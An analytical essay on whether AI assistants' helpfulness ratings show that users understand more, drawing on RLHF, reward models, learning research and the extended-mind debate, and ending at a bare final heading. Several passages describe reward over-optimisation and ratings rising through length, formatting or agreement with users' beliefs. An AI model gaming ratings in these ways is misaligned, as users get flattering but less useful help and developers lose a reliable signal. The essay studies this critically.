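# Whether an AI assistant's helpfulness ratings show that people understand more

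## What a helpfulness rating measures and what it leaves out

Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude judge them partly by how helpful people find their answers, and use those ratings in further training. The ratings are a proxy for something developers care about that is costly or slow to observe. For example, developers might care whether people understand more after using an assistant and can do more without it. It is not obvious that a helpfulness rating is a good proxy for that.

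### One fraction, three responses

Suppose a person asks an assistant for help with (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, an example of the problems that Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred online participants in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some of the participants had a chatbot beside the question. The assistant could reply with only the answer, 5/16. It could show the working: turn 1/2 into 4/8, subtract to get 3/8, multiply to get 15/48, and divide top and bottom by 3. Or it could hint that the two fractions in the brackets need a common denominator and leave the rest to the person.

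There are at least four ways to score these responses. Rated helpfulness is someone's judgement of the response, usually on reading it. Output quality is how good the response or the finished product is in itself, whoever did the work. Assisted performance is how well the person does the task with the assistant available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does comparable tasks once it has gone. For someone who is trying to get better at fractions, the scores might plausibly come out like this:

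| | Bare answer | Worked solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness | High if the person is in a hurry | Probably the highest | Probably the lowest |
| Output quality | Correct, no reasoning | Correct and complete | Accurate, but no result |
| Assisted performance | 5/16 within seconds | 5/16 within seconds | Slower, with some risk of a slip |
| Unaided performance a week later | About where it was before | Better if the person followed the steps, unchanged if they copied the last line | Best if the person finished the problem, no gain if they gave up |

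These entries are guesses, and the bottom row is the least certain. Liu and colleagues have some evidence on that row. In their second experiment, 61% of the people with access to the assistant said they used it mainly to get answers, and 27% said they used it for hints or clarifications. After they lost access, the answer-seekers solved an average of 65% of the next three problems, and the hint-seekers solved 76%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. Their similar scores on a short pretest make that a little less likely. The test also came immediately after the help stopped, so it doesn't show how they would have done a week later.

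An evaluator can observe the top three rows during the conversation but has to contact the person again later to observe the bottom row. For someone who only wants to scale a recipe, the bottom row may not matter, and 5/16 is the best reply.

### Where "helpful" came from

In a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed calling an assistant aligned with human values if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They explained "helpful" in two ways. In the opening pages, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, "as concisely and efficiently as possible". In an appendix, it always tries to do what is in people's best interests.

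For most requests, the concise and efficient reply is also the one that serves the person's best interests. But when someone with an exam next week asks about the fraction, the concise and efficient reply is 5/16, while a hint may serve them better. Askell and colleagues added that an assistant should ideally redirect ill-informed requests, so they meant more by helpfulness than plain compliance. But their feedback interface showed people two responses and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one, so each person had to decide which sense of "helpful" applied.

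*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported on models trained towards the same goal. The researchers were pleased with the results but worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface".

### How developers collect ratings

The simplest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on that training method, also describes scores from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) and comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. Raters can grade a comparison from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often reduce these grades to a win or loss before training. Developers commonly train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary information. Lambert says comparisons work well partly because people find it far easier to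 tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) hired about 40 contractors to judge responses from the InstructGPT models. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Contractors also scored each response for overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. The questions covered things such as whether the response followed the instruction, made up facts, contained violent content or gave harmful advice, but none covered whether the user would understand anything better after reading it.

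The written guidance for contractors in the final evaluations described a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. Its examples included using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. None of these examples would lead a contractor to rank the fraction hint above the worked solution.

The contractors had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor with only the prompt to go on could misjudge what the user wanted. Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered quite high for such a loosely defined task. This agreement shows that the raters share a standard, but not that responses meeting it teach someone fractions, because nobody in the process had to solve any fraction problems.

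### From ratings to training

To train on choices, developers first turn them into numbers. The usual tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out how it enters present-day training. Each response A gets a score r(A), called its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

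P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. So if raters chose the worked solution over the hint 88 times in 100, the formula would score the worked solution about two points higher.

Developers train a second model, the reward model, to produce these scores from a prompt and a response. For every recorded choice, they compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjust the model to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores the chosen response one point below.

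The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point by convention, and they used the average score of responses their contractors had written. Comparing two rewards shows which response raters would probably pick, not how much benefit either provides. Lambert points out that the response they pick may still be wrong, since all the options may be wrong.

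Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure that puts the reward model to work. In the version of Ouyang and colleagues it has three steps:

1. Contractors write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and developers train a language model to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank the model's own responses to about 33,000 prompts, and developers train the reward model on the rankings.
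3. The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The third step increases the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's responses have drifted from those of the model produced by the first step, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a model's scores keep rising but its answers don't really improve.

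Each round of that third step consists of a single prompt and a single response, and it ends when the reward model scores the response. The calculation doesn't include whether the person could then do the next fraction alone or came back to ask for that one too.

### What developers have added since

In 2026, developers train assistants on much more than contractors' choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now often use data generated from written specifications or "constitutions", documents that state how an assistant should behave. In Anthropic's version, which Lambert describes, a language model reads two responses together with a principle from the constitution and picks the response that fits better. Its choices replace human ones. Much of the appeal is the lower price. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more,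 sometimes above ten, and the cost of one label from a model at under a cent.

Model-generated feedback can also be richer than a single pick. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers reward models that write a critique of a response before scoring it. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a model writes for a particular prompt and then uses for grading. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, they use verifiable rewards, which are given for correct answers and don't depend on anyone's opinion.

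Verifiable rewards help if the worry is that raters fall for fluent mistakes. A checker that looks for 5/16 in the fraction example measures output quality very well, but it would pass both the bare answer and the worked solution and fail the hint. A constitution or rubric could include a line about leaving the last step to the learner, but somebody has to decide to add it, and the grader still sees only the response. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback is still central, and most of the preference data in use captures what people want in the short term.

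### How to test understanding and learning

Understanding here means grasping how and why something is so. Defining it by what a person can do makes it less vague and easier to measure: people show understanding by explaining something, applying it to new cases and spotting errors. Learning is a lasting gain in unaided performance. The evidence for it is retention, meaning the gain survives a delay, and transfer, meaning it carries over to new kinds of problems.

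The fraction gives a test for each:

- Explanation: why does 1/2 have to become 4/8 before the subtraction, when the multiplication needs no such step?
- Retention: a week later and without help, work out (4/5 − 1/2) × 2/3.
- Transfer: a tank is 5/6 full, someone drains a third of a tank, then uses three quarters of what remains. How much did they use? (No one has told the person which operations to apply.)
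- Error-spotting: what is wrong with 7/8 − 1/2 = 6/6? A person who understands fractions may notice, before finding the faulty step, that taking a half away from something less than one cannot leave one.

These results don't always occur together. Someone may remember the routine for years without being able to say why it works, or explain it well today and forget it within days. Psychologists draw a related distinction between performance during practice and lasting learning.

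Even studies that look past ratings often don't measure whether people understand more. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) separates the step-by-step plans that people prefer from the plans that actually help them, a distinction most assistant training doesn't make. But it counts a plan as helpful if people who follow it answer a maths or trivia question accurately and quickly, which is a measure of assisted performance. A person could do very well with a good plan on the screen and be no better at such questions the next day.

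### Why use a proxy at all

Collecting a rating takes seconds, but measuring a learning outcome takes days or weeks and requires a comparison group, because people also improve for other reasons. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice, and they showed the correct solution to anyone who answered wrongly, whether or not that person had an assistant. If they had tested only the people with the assistant, they could not have told how much it helped or hurt.

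Measuring understanding also costs far more than collecting ratings. Liu and colleagues' second experiment compared having one assistant with not having it, and tested people without a delay. They paid 667 participants $3.40 each, or roughly $2,270 in total. At a dollar a label, the same money would buy more than two thousand choices between responses. RLHF requires tens of thousands of those choices, then a new score for every answer the model produces in the third step, and no one can wait a week for each score. A test given a week later also wouldn't show which response had helped, since by then the person may have read a hundred others or asked a friend.

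The practical case for a proxy is strong, but whether ratings are a good one depends on two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether, before anyone optimises an assistant for ratings, people generally learn more from the responses they rate higher. To find out, researchers would have to collect both ratings and later unaided test results for the same responses. The second is whether ratings still track learning after the assistant has been trained to earn them. To answer that, researchers would have to compare assistants that have had more and less of that training.

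Clear explanations might both earn high ratings and teach well, so ratings and learning could rise together in an untrained assistant's answers. But training rewards whatever raises the rating, and Lambert lists several things that can raise it without making an answer clearer, including length, formatting habits and agreement with what the user already believes. Ratings may therefore become a poor guide to learning once an assistant is trained to maximise them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for the measure.

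## The case for trusting ratings and good output

Someone can accept everything above about what ratings leave out and still think developers should go by ratings or by the quality of the finished work. The argument for ratings concerns who decides what an answer is for, while the argument for judging the finished work concerns whose ability matters. The two conflict when, for example, a person loves an answer that makes their essay worse, because the first favours the answer and the second counts against it.

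### Users know what they came for

A person who types in (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 may be scaling a recipe, checking finished homework or revising for an exam, and only they know which. If they give the bare answer a thumbs-up, the simplest explanation is that they wanted the bare answer. A test a week later would penalize the cook for not learning something they never set out to learn.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who rely heavily on an assistant. Such use might extend their thinking, support it or be a harmful dependency. The user, rather than the institution, is often "uniquely positioned to provide" the evidence needed to tell which.

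There is also a moral case for trusting ratings. Sharma and colleagues worry about training on short-term approval, but they also hold that values are personal, and that an assistant which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its designers' intentions. The same concern applies to teaching, since an assistant that gives a hint when someone asks for the answer is deciding for them how to spend their time. Sharma and colleagues also allow that when people approve of handing over their own judgement, the approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

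### How many requests seek learning

This argument applies most widely if people mostly want results, but the largest recent count suggests that they often want to learn as well. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to label 249,834 consumer conversations with Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. The model classified the user as trying to learn, understand or acquire knowledge in about 70% of them. The assistant taught in some way in 67% of those, or about 47% of all the conversations. Only 15% of the teaching conversations were academic help, while health and lifestyle accounted for 18% and software development for another 18%.

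Other ways of counting give much lower figures. Shao and colleagues also labelled what users mainly did with the assistant's output, and asking for explanation or detail was far from the most common behaviour. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with work and coursework making up the rest.

| What the researchers counted | Conversations | Share |
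|---|---|---|
| User trying to learn, understand or acquire knowledge | Claude, all topics | About 70% |
| Assistant teaching in some way | Claude, all topics | About 47% |
| User mainly asking for explanation or detail | Claude, high-stakes tasks | 21% |
| User mainly asking for explanation or detail | Claude, consequential tasks (one step below high-stakes) | 11% |
| Coursework | ChatGPT, India | About 20%, the remainder after work and personal use |

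None of these rows measures how many people want a lasting skill. The 70% figure is broad enough to include someone asking what a word means. It also depends on a labelling scheme that was barely tested. For each label, the researchers compared the model's judgements with their own on ten conversations, then revised the instructions until the two agreed on all ten. Coursework is a poor measure of learning, because a student can ask for a finished essay and a retired person can ask how vaccines work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that even in an experiment about learning, 26% of ChatGPT conversations were automation, where roughly speaking the student handed the work over, and 49% were augmentation of the student's own work. Counts by topic are even less useful. Writing makes up 33% of the conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*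 (2026), but someone who asks for help with a cover letter may or may not want to write the next one alone.

Shao and colleagues also compared 19 countries by how ready their governments were to use AI. The assistant taught at about the same rate everywhere, but users in higher-readiness countries sought understanding more often (a correlation of 0.54) and used the output directly less often (−0.46). A defender of ratings could say that people in different places want different things, but it may also be that some people know better than others how to get an explanation from an assistant. The correlations can't distinguish between these possibilities.

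The claim that most requests are for a result rather than for learning is doubtful if "learning" includes any attempt to understand something. It may well be true if learning means a lasting gain in what a person can do alone, but the researchers in these studies didn't ask users whether they wanted that.

### Knowing the aim and knowing whether it was met

Even if users have the final say over their aims, they may not be able to tell from reading an answer whether it has met those aims. Someone cooking from an answer finds out within the hour, but someone revising for an exam wants to be able to do fractions next week, so a rating given today can only be a forecast. If the standard is serving what the user wants, as the argument holds, then a later test without the assistant is the better measure for the person revising. Experiments are needed to find out how accurate such forecasts are.

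The argument also applies mainly to ratings from the person who made the request. It gives much less support to ratings from contractors and language models, which make up a large part of the training data, because these raters have no special knowledge of what the user wanted.

Defenders of ratings can reasonably answer the usage figures by pointing out that a person who asks what a blood test result means wants to understand it now, not learn to interpret blood tests. Many of the conversations behind the 70% figure are probably like this, and a rating is a reasonable measure of whether the explanation made sense to the person. People who want practice can also ask for hints, as some participants in the study by Liu and colleagues did. This argument supports trusting ratings for a great many requests, but not for those from the person with the exam.

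### The person and the tool as one system

The second, more radical argument is that the person's ability without the assistant may not matter so much. Its philosophical source is *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which describes someone judging whether a shape on a screen will fit into a socket. The person could rotate the shape in their head, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers expect readers to count the implant's work as thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Citing that difference doesn't show that the button's work isn't thinking, because whether the skull matters is the point in dispute.

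In the computer game Tetris, turning a piece by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players also turn pieces to find out whether they fit, so the button helps them think as well as act. Clark and Chalmers draw from this the general principle that a process in the world is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking when done in the head.

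Clark and Chalmers extend the principle to beliefs with two characters who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, so he looks there for the address. Because the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked up the address.

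If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing people without their assistant seems rather strange. Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, but Inga couldn't find it either if a surgeon removed the relevant part of her memory. Clark and Chalmers make the same comparison, saying that a person's competence drops when the external part is removed "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". On this view, the person and the assistant should be judged by what they achieve together. Taken far enough, the view also changes what it means to understand fractions, because a person with an assistant could pass all the usual tests and a defender could say that the pair understands fractions.

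Clark and Chalmers don't accept every tool as part of the mind, however. They list four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They regard the first three conditions as crucial and the fourth as debatable. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of them, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They were more open to other people playing the role, such as an accountant or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Today an assistant on a phone could meet the first two conditions for a heavy user, but it fails the fourth whenever it produces something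 new.

Clark has since welcomed AI, with a reservation. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he expected that we would "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." But he also coined the term "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) explains as the practices people need so that the thinking they hand over adds to their abilities rather than degrading them. Other philosophers doubt that generative AI fits the 1998 picture. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) place it somewhere between a person's own directed creation and an extended process, because the AI itself keeps producing structured material.

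Even if an assistant does qualify, the conclusion about testing doesn't follow. Clark and Chalmers offer a theory of where thinking takes place, and an arrangement can count as thinking without being a good one. They also concede that the set of abilities people carry everywhere is "of interest in its own right", which is enough to justify measuring those abilities. The theory doesn't require people to give them up either. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper but could have done it mentally. They see no reason why being able to do it mentally should stop the paper method from counting as extended thinking.

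### Calculators, satellite navigation and skills nobody misses

A less philosophical version of the argument is based on a comparison with older tools. People rely on calculators for arithmetic and satellite navigation for finding routes, and many are content to do so. They may never notice if their long division gets worse.

Sharma and colleagues explain why such a loss can be harmless, using the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. This person still knows where they are and can still go where they want. They would call the loss disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. This is a stronger position than saying that convenience outweighs some harm, because it implies that there may be no harm at all.

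The damage may also be limited to the skill that people hand over. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, separate learned skills such as arithmetic from basic abilities such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). They expect skills to decay when people stop practising, but think basic abilities may hold up better. Their evidence is indirect. Studies of cognitive training generally find that people improve on the task they practise and not much beyond it, which suggests that basic abilities are hard to change. Cash and colleagues leave open what decades of handing work to AI would do, and what would happen to someone who started in early childhood.

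These precedents are weaker for assistants. A calculator does a narrow job and almost always does it correctly, so most mistakes come from what someone typed in. A navigation system's failures are often obvious, as when it loses its signal or directs the driver to a road that isn't there, but an assistant's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Assistants also involve a much wider range of skills, including weighing evidence and following an argument, which are close to what Sharma and colleagues mean by seeing the world accurately. A person who learned arithmetic before getting a calculator can still do it by hand, while a beginner who hands over the practice may never acquire the skill. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), writing from within the extended-cognition tradition, similarly warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*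 that generative AI may reduce students' own mental activity.

### Scoring people and AI together

If what matters is how well a person and an AI work together, evaluators should test them together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed this in a 2025 position paper, *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*. According to *UpBench* (2025), they want to move from testing AI alone to "centaur" evaluations, in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. (In chess, a centaur is a human player working with a computer.) *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges that such tests are hard to run, but argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs the difficulties.

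*CentaurEval* (2025) uses a set of programming problems to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 15 highest-performing participants, 12 reported relying on the AI strategically, and experts who read the logs found that strong performers reasoned actively with it to reach better solutions. This gives some support to the second argument, because skilled use of the tool looks like an ability in its own right, and a test without the tool can't measure it.

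Centaur evaluation doesn't support trusting ratings, because it scores what people and AI accomplish together, and approval can move in the opposite direction from those scores. *UpBench* cites research by Honeycutt and colleagues suggesting that people who are allowed to give feedback may trust a system less even when its accuracy improves.

A joint score can also rise while the person contributes less. Suppose that a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 70 alone and together they score 85. A year later, the person scores 45 alone, a better AI scores 88 and together they score 89. The joint score has risen by 4 points, while the person's contribution beyond what the AI could do alone has fallen from 15 points to 1. An evaluator who reported only the joint score would call this progress, and for the employer it might be. To see that the person's own score has fallen, the evaluator has to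 test the person alone more than once. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers ask both what the pair achieves and how working together affects what the person can do without the tool.

### When the tool is missing or wrong

The second argument holds only if the assistant stays available. Clark and Chalmers allow for brief interruptions, since Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep either. But in an exam or a job interview, the person loses the assistant just when they need the ability. A company can also change a model, raise its price or withdraw it, which can't happen to Otto's notebook.

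Defenders can reply that the fault lies with whoever takes the tool away. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that disrupting a system someone reasons with requires a justification proportionate to what it cuts off, even if the system only supports the person's thinking and is not part of their mind. That might be a fair complaint against a company that withdraws a model without warning, but it is weaker against an examiner, whose job is to find out what the candidate can do alone.

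Errors are a more serious problem because they arise while the tool is working as usual. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street. He endorses the entry automatically, as their third condition demands, and walks to the wrong place. In an experiment described in New Scientist, researchers secretly added a word to lists that people had typed themselves, and people tended to trust it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* identifies automatic endorsement as the main way human–AI teams fail, and concludes that people who use a language model well consult it rather than treat it as an extension of themselves. This is a problem for the extended-mind defence, because users who meet the third condition by accepting every answer will miss the errors, and checking the answers takes some skill of their own.

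Suppose the assistant tells someone that (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 is 5/4. A person with a feel for fractions sees at once that this is impossible, because the part in brackets is less than one and multiplying it by 5/6 makes it smaller still, but a person who has lost that feel, or never had it, copies down 5/4. By Sharma and colleagues' standard, this loss does matter, because the person needed the skill to see that the answer was false.

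The best reply is that a better tool can make up for a worse checker. If an assistant gets a fraction e of its answers wrong and the user catches a fraction c of those errors, the share of answers that end up wrong is

e × (1 − c).

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of answers wrong and its user catches 60% of those errors, so 2% of answers end up wrong. If the user's skill fades until they catch only 10%, the share rises to 4.5%. But if the assistant's error rate meanwhile falls to 1%, the share is only 0.9%. Under these assumptions, fewer answers end up wrong than at the start once the assistant's error rate drops below about 2.2%, despite the user's loss of skill. Defenders can add that a second program or a specialist can check the answers instead of the user, much as most drivers leave their brakes to a mechanic.

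This reply is convincing for routine tasks with reliable tools. It is less convincing when the remaining errors are the serious ones, or when specialists are losing the skill too, as may have happened to some doctors who used AI to look for growths in the bowel. Users who can no longer check the answers also can't tell whether the error rate has fallen far enough, so they have to rely on someone else's measurement. Their own ratings don't measure it, because a person who doesn't notice that 5/4 is wrong has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

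## The case for measuring what the person can do alone

The opposing position is that developers who want to know whether people understand more after using an assistant have to test those people without it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A benefit to understanding is a change in the person, which shows in what they can do afterwards.
2. A rating is a reaction to a response, and people usually give it as soon as they have read the response.
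3. The two have different causes: what makes someone like a response isn't what changes them.
4. So one can rise while the other falls.

Someone who follows Clark and Chalmers may reject the first premise, because they would count the assistant as part of the system that understands. The second premise describes how developers collect most ratings, but a person who rated an explanation after taking the exam would know much more about how it had helped them.

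The third premise needs the most support, and as it stands it is too weak for the conclusion. Ratings and learning can have different causes and still rise and fall together, as they might when an explanation is clear. The conclusion follows only if something raises ratings while lowering learning, and the main candidate is help that spares people effort.

### Performance during practice and lasting learning

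In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review decades of experiments on the difference between lasting learning and performance, which is what an instructor can observe during practice or right after it. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention in terms of weeks, months and years. A person's score while using an AI assistant is performance in this sense, and so is their score on a problem they do alone a minute later.

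The distinction goes back to experiments on rats. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, their errors quickly fell to roughly the level of the group that had always found it. The rats had evidently learned the maze earlier, but their behavior hadn't shown it.

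Later experiments found that performance can also improve without much learning, and that some conditions improve one while worsening the other. Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that tend to make practice harder and less successful but improve retention and transfer. Well-studied examples include spacing out practice, self-testing and generating answers.

Spacing means spreading practice out instead of doing it all at once. In one experiment, high-school students studied French vocabulary for either 30 minutes on one day or 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same immediately afterwards, but a week later the students who had spaced their study remembered more. Mixing different types of problem has a similar effect. People learning to calculate the volumes of four shapes solved more practice problems when they finished one shape before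 starting the next, but a week later those who had practised the shapes in a mixed order did better.

Self-testing means trying to recall something instead of reading it again. In a 2003 experiment, some people studied a list of 40 words five times, while others studied it once and then tried to recall it four times. The people who kept studying recalled far more after five minutes, but they forgot about 75% of it within a week. The people who tested themselves forgot only about 30% and remembered more at the end of the week. The advantage isn't always large. In a 1978 experiment, people recalled 50% after repeated study and 28% after repeated testing when checked five minutes later, but 23% and 25% two days later.

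Generating means producing an answer before seeing it. People who complete "hot–???" themselves tend to remember the missing word better than if they had read the finished pair. Even wrong guesses can help. When experimenters showed people the word "whale" and asked them to predict its partner, almost nobody guessed "mammal", but the failed attempt still improved their memory of the pair.

The closest parallel to an assistant that does the work may be an experiment in which people practised following a target with a joystick, some with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, they did worse than people who had practised unguided and no better than people who had only watched.

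Many of these experiments used word lists or simple movements, which are very different from understanding why fractions need a common denominator. The geometry experiment is closer to that kind of understanding. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, a chatbot likewise raised scores during practice and lowered them after it was removed.

### Why effortless help feels good and teaches less

Soderstrom and Bjork describe a theory from 1992 that explains these results with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily someone can bring something to mind right now. Storage strength is how firmly it connects to the rest of what they know. Performance depends on retrieval strength, while storage strength slows forgetting. The theory's central claim is that practising something adds less storage strength the easier it already is to bring to mind.

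Someone who asks for (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 and gets the worked solution doesn't have to remember that the fractions need a common denominator or work out which one, because the solution shows 1/2 turned into 4/8. With the step already so accessible, reading it adds little storage strength. Reading is also quick and free of mistakes, so the person feels they have learned the method. Surveys and experiments have found that people often take this kind of ease as a sign of learning. They then rate the response when its contents are easiest to recall. Over the next week retrieval strength fades, with little storage strength to slow the loss, and they may be no better at such problems than before.

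With a hint, the same person has to search their memory for the rule, may try a wrong denominator first, and takes longer to finish. On this theory, the search strengthens the memory but also makes the response less pleasant to use. British postal workers who learned a new keyboard skill in more widely spaced sessions retained it better but were less satisfied with their training, because they felt they were falling behind.

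Responses that people dislike don't necessarily teach more. Soderstrom and Bjork note that difficulties become undesirable when the learner can't overcome them. For someone who has never learned about common denominators, the hint may be useless, and the worked solution may be the only response that teaches anything. A low rating could come from a useful struggle or from a hint that was too hard, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

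### The feeling of understanding

A separate argument, from philosophy, is about explanations rather than practice. When an explanation works, people feel that things fit together. Charles Peirce wrote that a good explanation is "turned back and forth like a key in a lock". Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, replies that alchemists surely felt that their explanations fit too. The ancient physician Galen must have found it just as satisfying to diagnose melancholy, wrongly, as the result of black bile.

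Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once one knows it. Worked solutions may be especially likely to cause this bias, since each line can look like something the reader would have thought of. Trout accepts that the feeling sometimes accompanies very secure explanations, such as Darwin's account of natural selection, but he holds that it is a valid sign of understanding only when the explanation is accurate.

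That condition limits how far his argument applies here. Alchemy was false, but the answer 5/16 is true, so a defender of ratings could say the feeling is a sound guide as long as the assistant is accurate. Other philosophers also object to Trout's view, including De Regt (2004), who defends a pragmatic conception of understanding against it in *Making sense of understanding*. But Trout and De Regt agree on a point that matters more for assistants. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. A test can measure those abilities directly.

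People also misjudge how well they understand things that have good explanations. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) concludes from experiments by Keil and his co-authors that ordinary people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things, and argues that scientists may too.

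The participants discovered the gap in their understanding because they had to explain how zips work. Nobody had given them a false account. They were rating their own knowledge rather than an assistant's answer, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people overrate answers. But it does suggest that someone could read a correct explanation of common denominators, feel sure they understood it, and find out otherwise only when a friend asked them to explain it.

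### How clarity can end an inquiry too early

*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) argues that people use the feeling of understanding as a rough sign that they have thought enough, and keep thinking while they feel confused. Nguyen considers this a reasonable habit, since nobody has time to investigate everything fully. But anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

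Nguyen explains how someone might create an illusion of understanding by starting from what real understanding is like. People who understand a subject can easily sort new cases, see connections, come up with explanations and pass them on. A manipulator needs a system of ideas that makes all this feel easy. Conspiracy theories often do, because they give their followers a ready explanation for almost any event, including criticism of the theory. Manipulators have an advantage over honest explainers because their system doesn't have to be true, so they can design it purely for ease. The illusion also only has to last until people stop looking.

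The same thing can happen without a manipulator. Nguyen points out that an excellent pastry shop is a bad environment for someone trying to eat healthily, though the baker means no harm. An assistant's fluent, complete answers could lead people to stop thinking early even if nobody at the company wanted that. In the fraction example, the worked solution ends with the answer, while the hint gives the person a reason to keep thinking.

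Nguyen's other main example is how institutions turn complicated values into numbers. A university that scores its teaching can easily add up the scores, compare departments and justify its decisions, and this ease can discourage people from asking whether the scores capture a good education. Helpfulness ratings likewise turn conversations into numbers that developers can average and compare across models, so developers may also stop asking questions too soon.

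This argument is more speculative than the research on practice. Nguyen presents the stopping habit as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and recommends learning to be suspicious of ideas that seem too clear. In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) argues that an experience of clarity can sometimes compel belief. If so, suspicion may not be enough, and people would do better to test their understanding.

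### Correcting the assistant

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have another reason to care about what people can do alone. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, under the heading "You get what you measure", Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce someone's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge. Christiano thought people could notice and fix bad measures for a while, but that this would become too hard for human reasoning as the systems grew more complex.

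Ratings are one of the ways people correct an assistant. If a user misses an error such as 5/4, the developer may record a success and train the assistant on it. So even developers who care only about good answers have a reason to test what people can do alone.

Christiano was making a prediction, not reporting data. His argument doesn't require every user to be a good judge, as long as somebody can tell whether the specialists and programs that check answers are doing it well. The argument is a good reason to test what specialists and a sample of users can do alone, but a much weaker reason to turn every conversation into a lesson.

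### When the feeling is reliable

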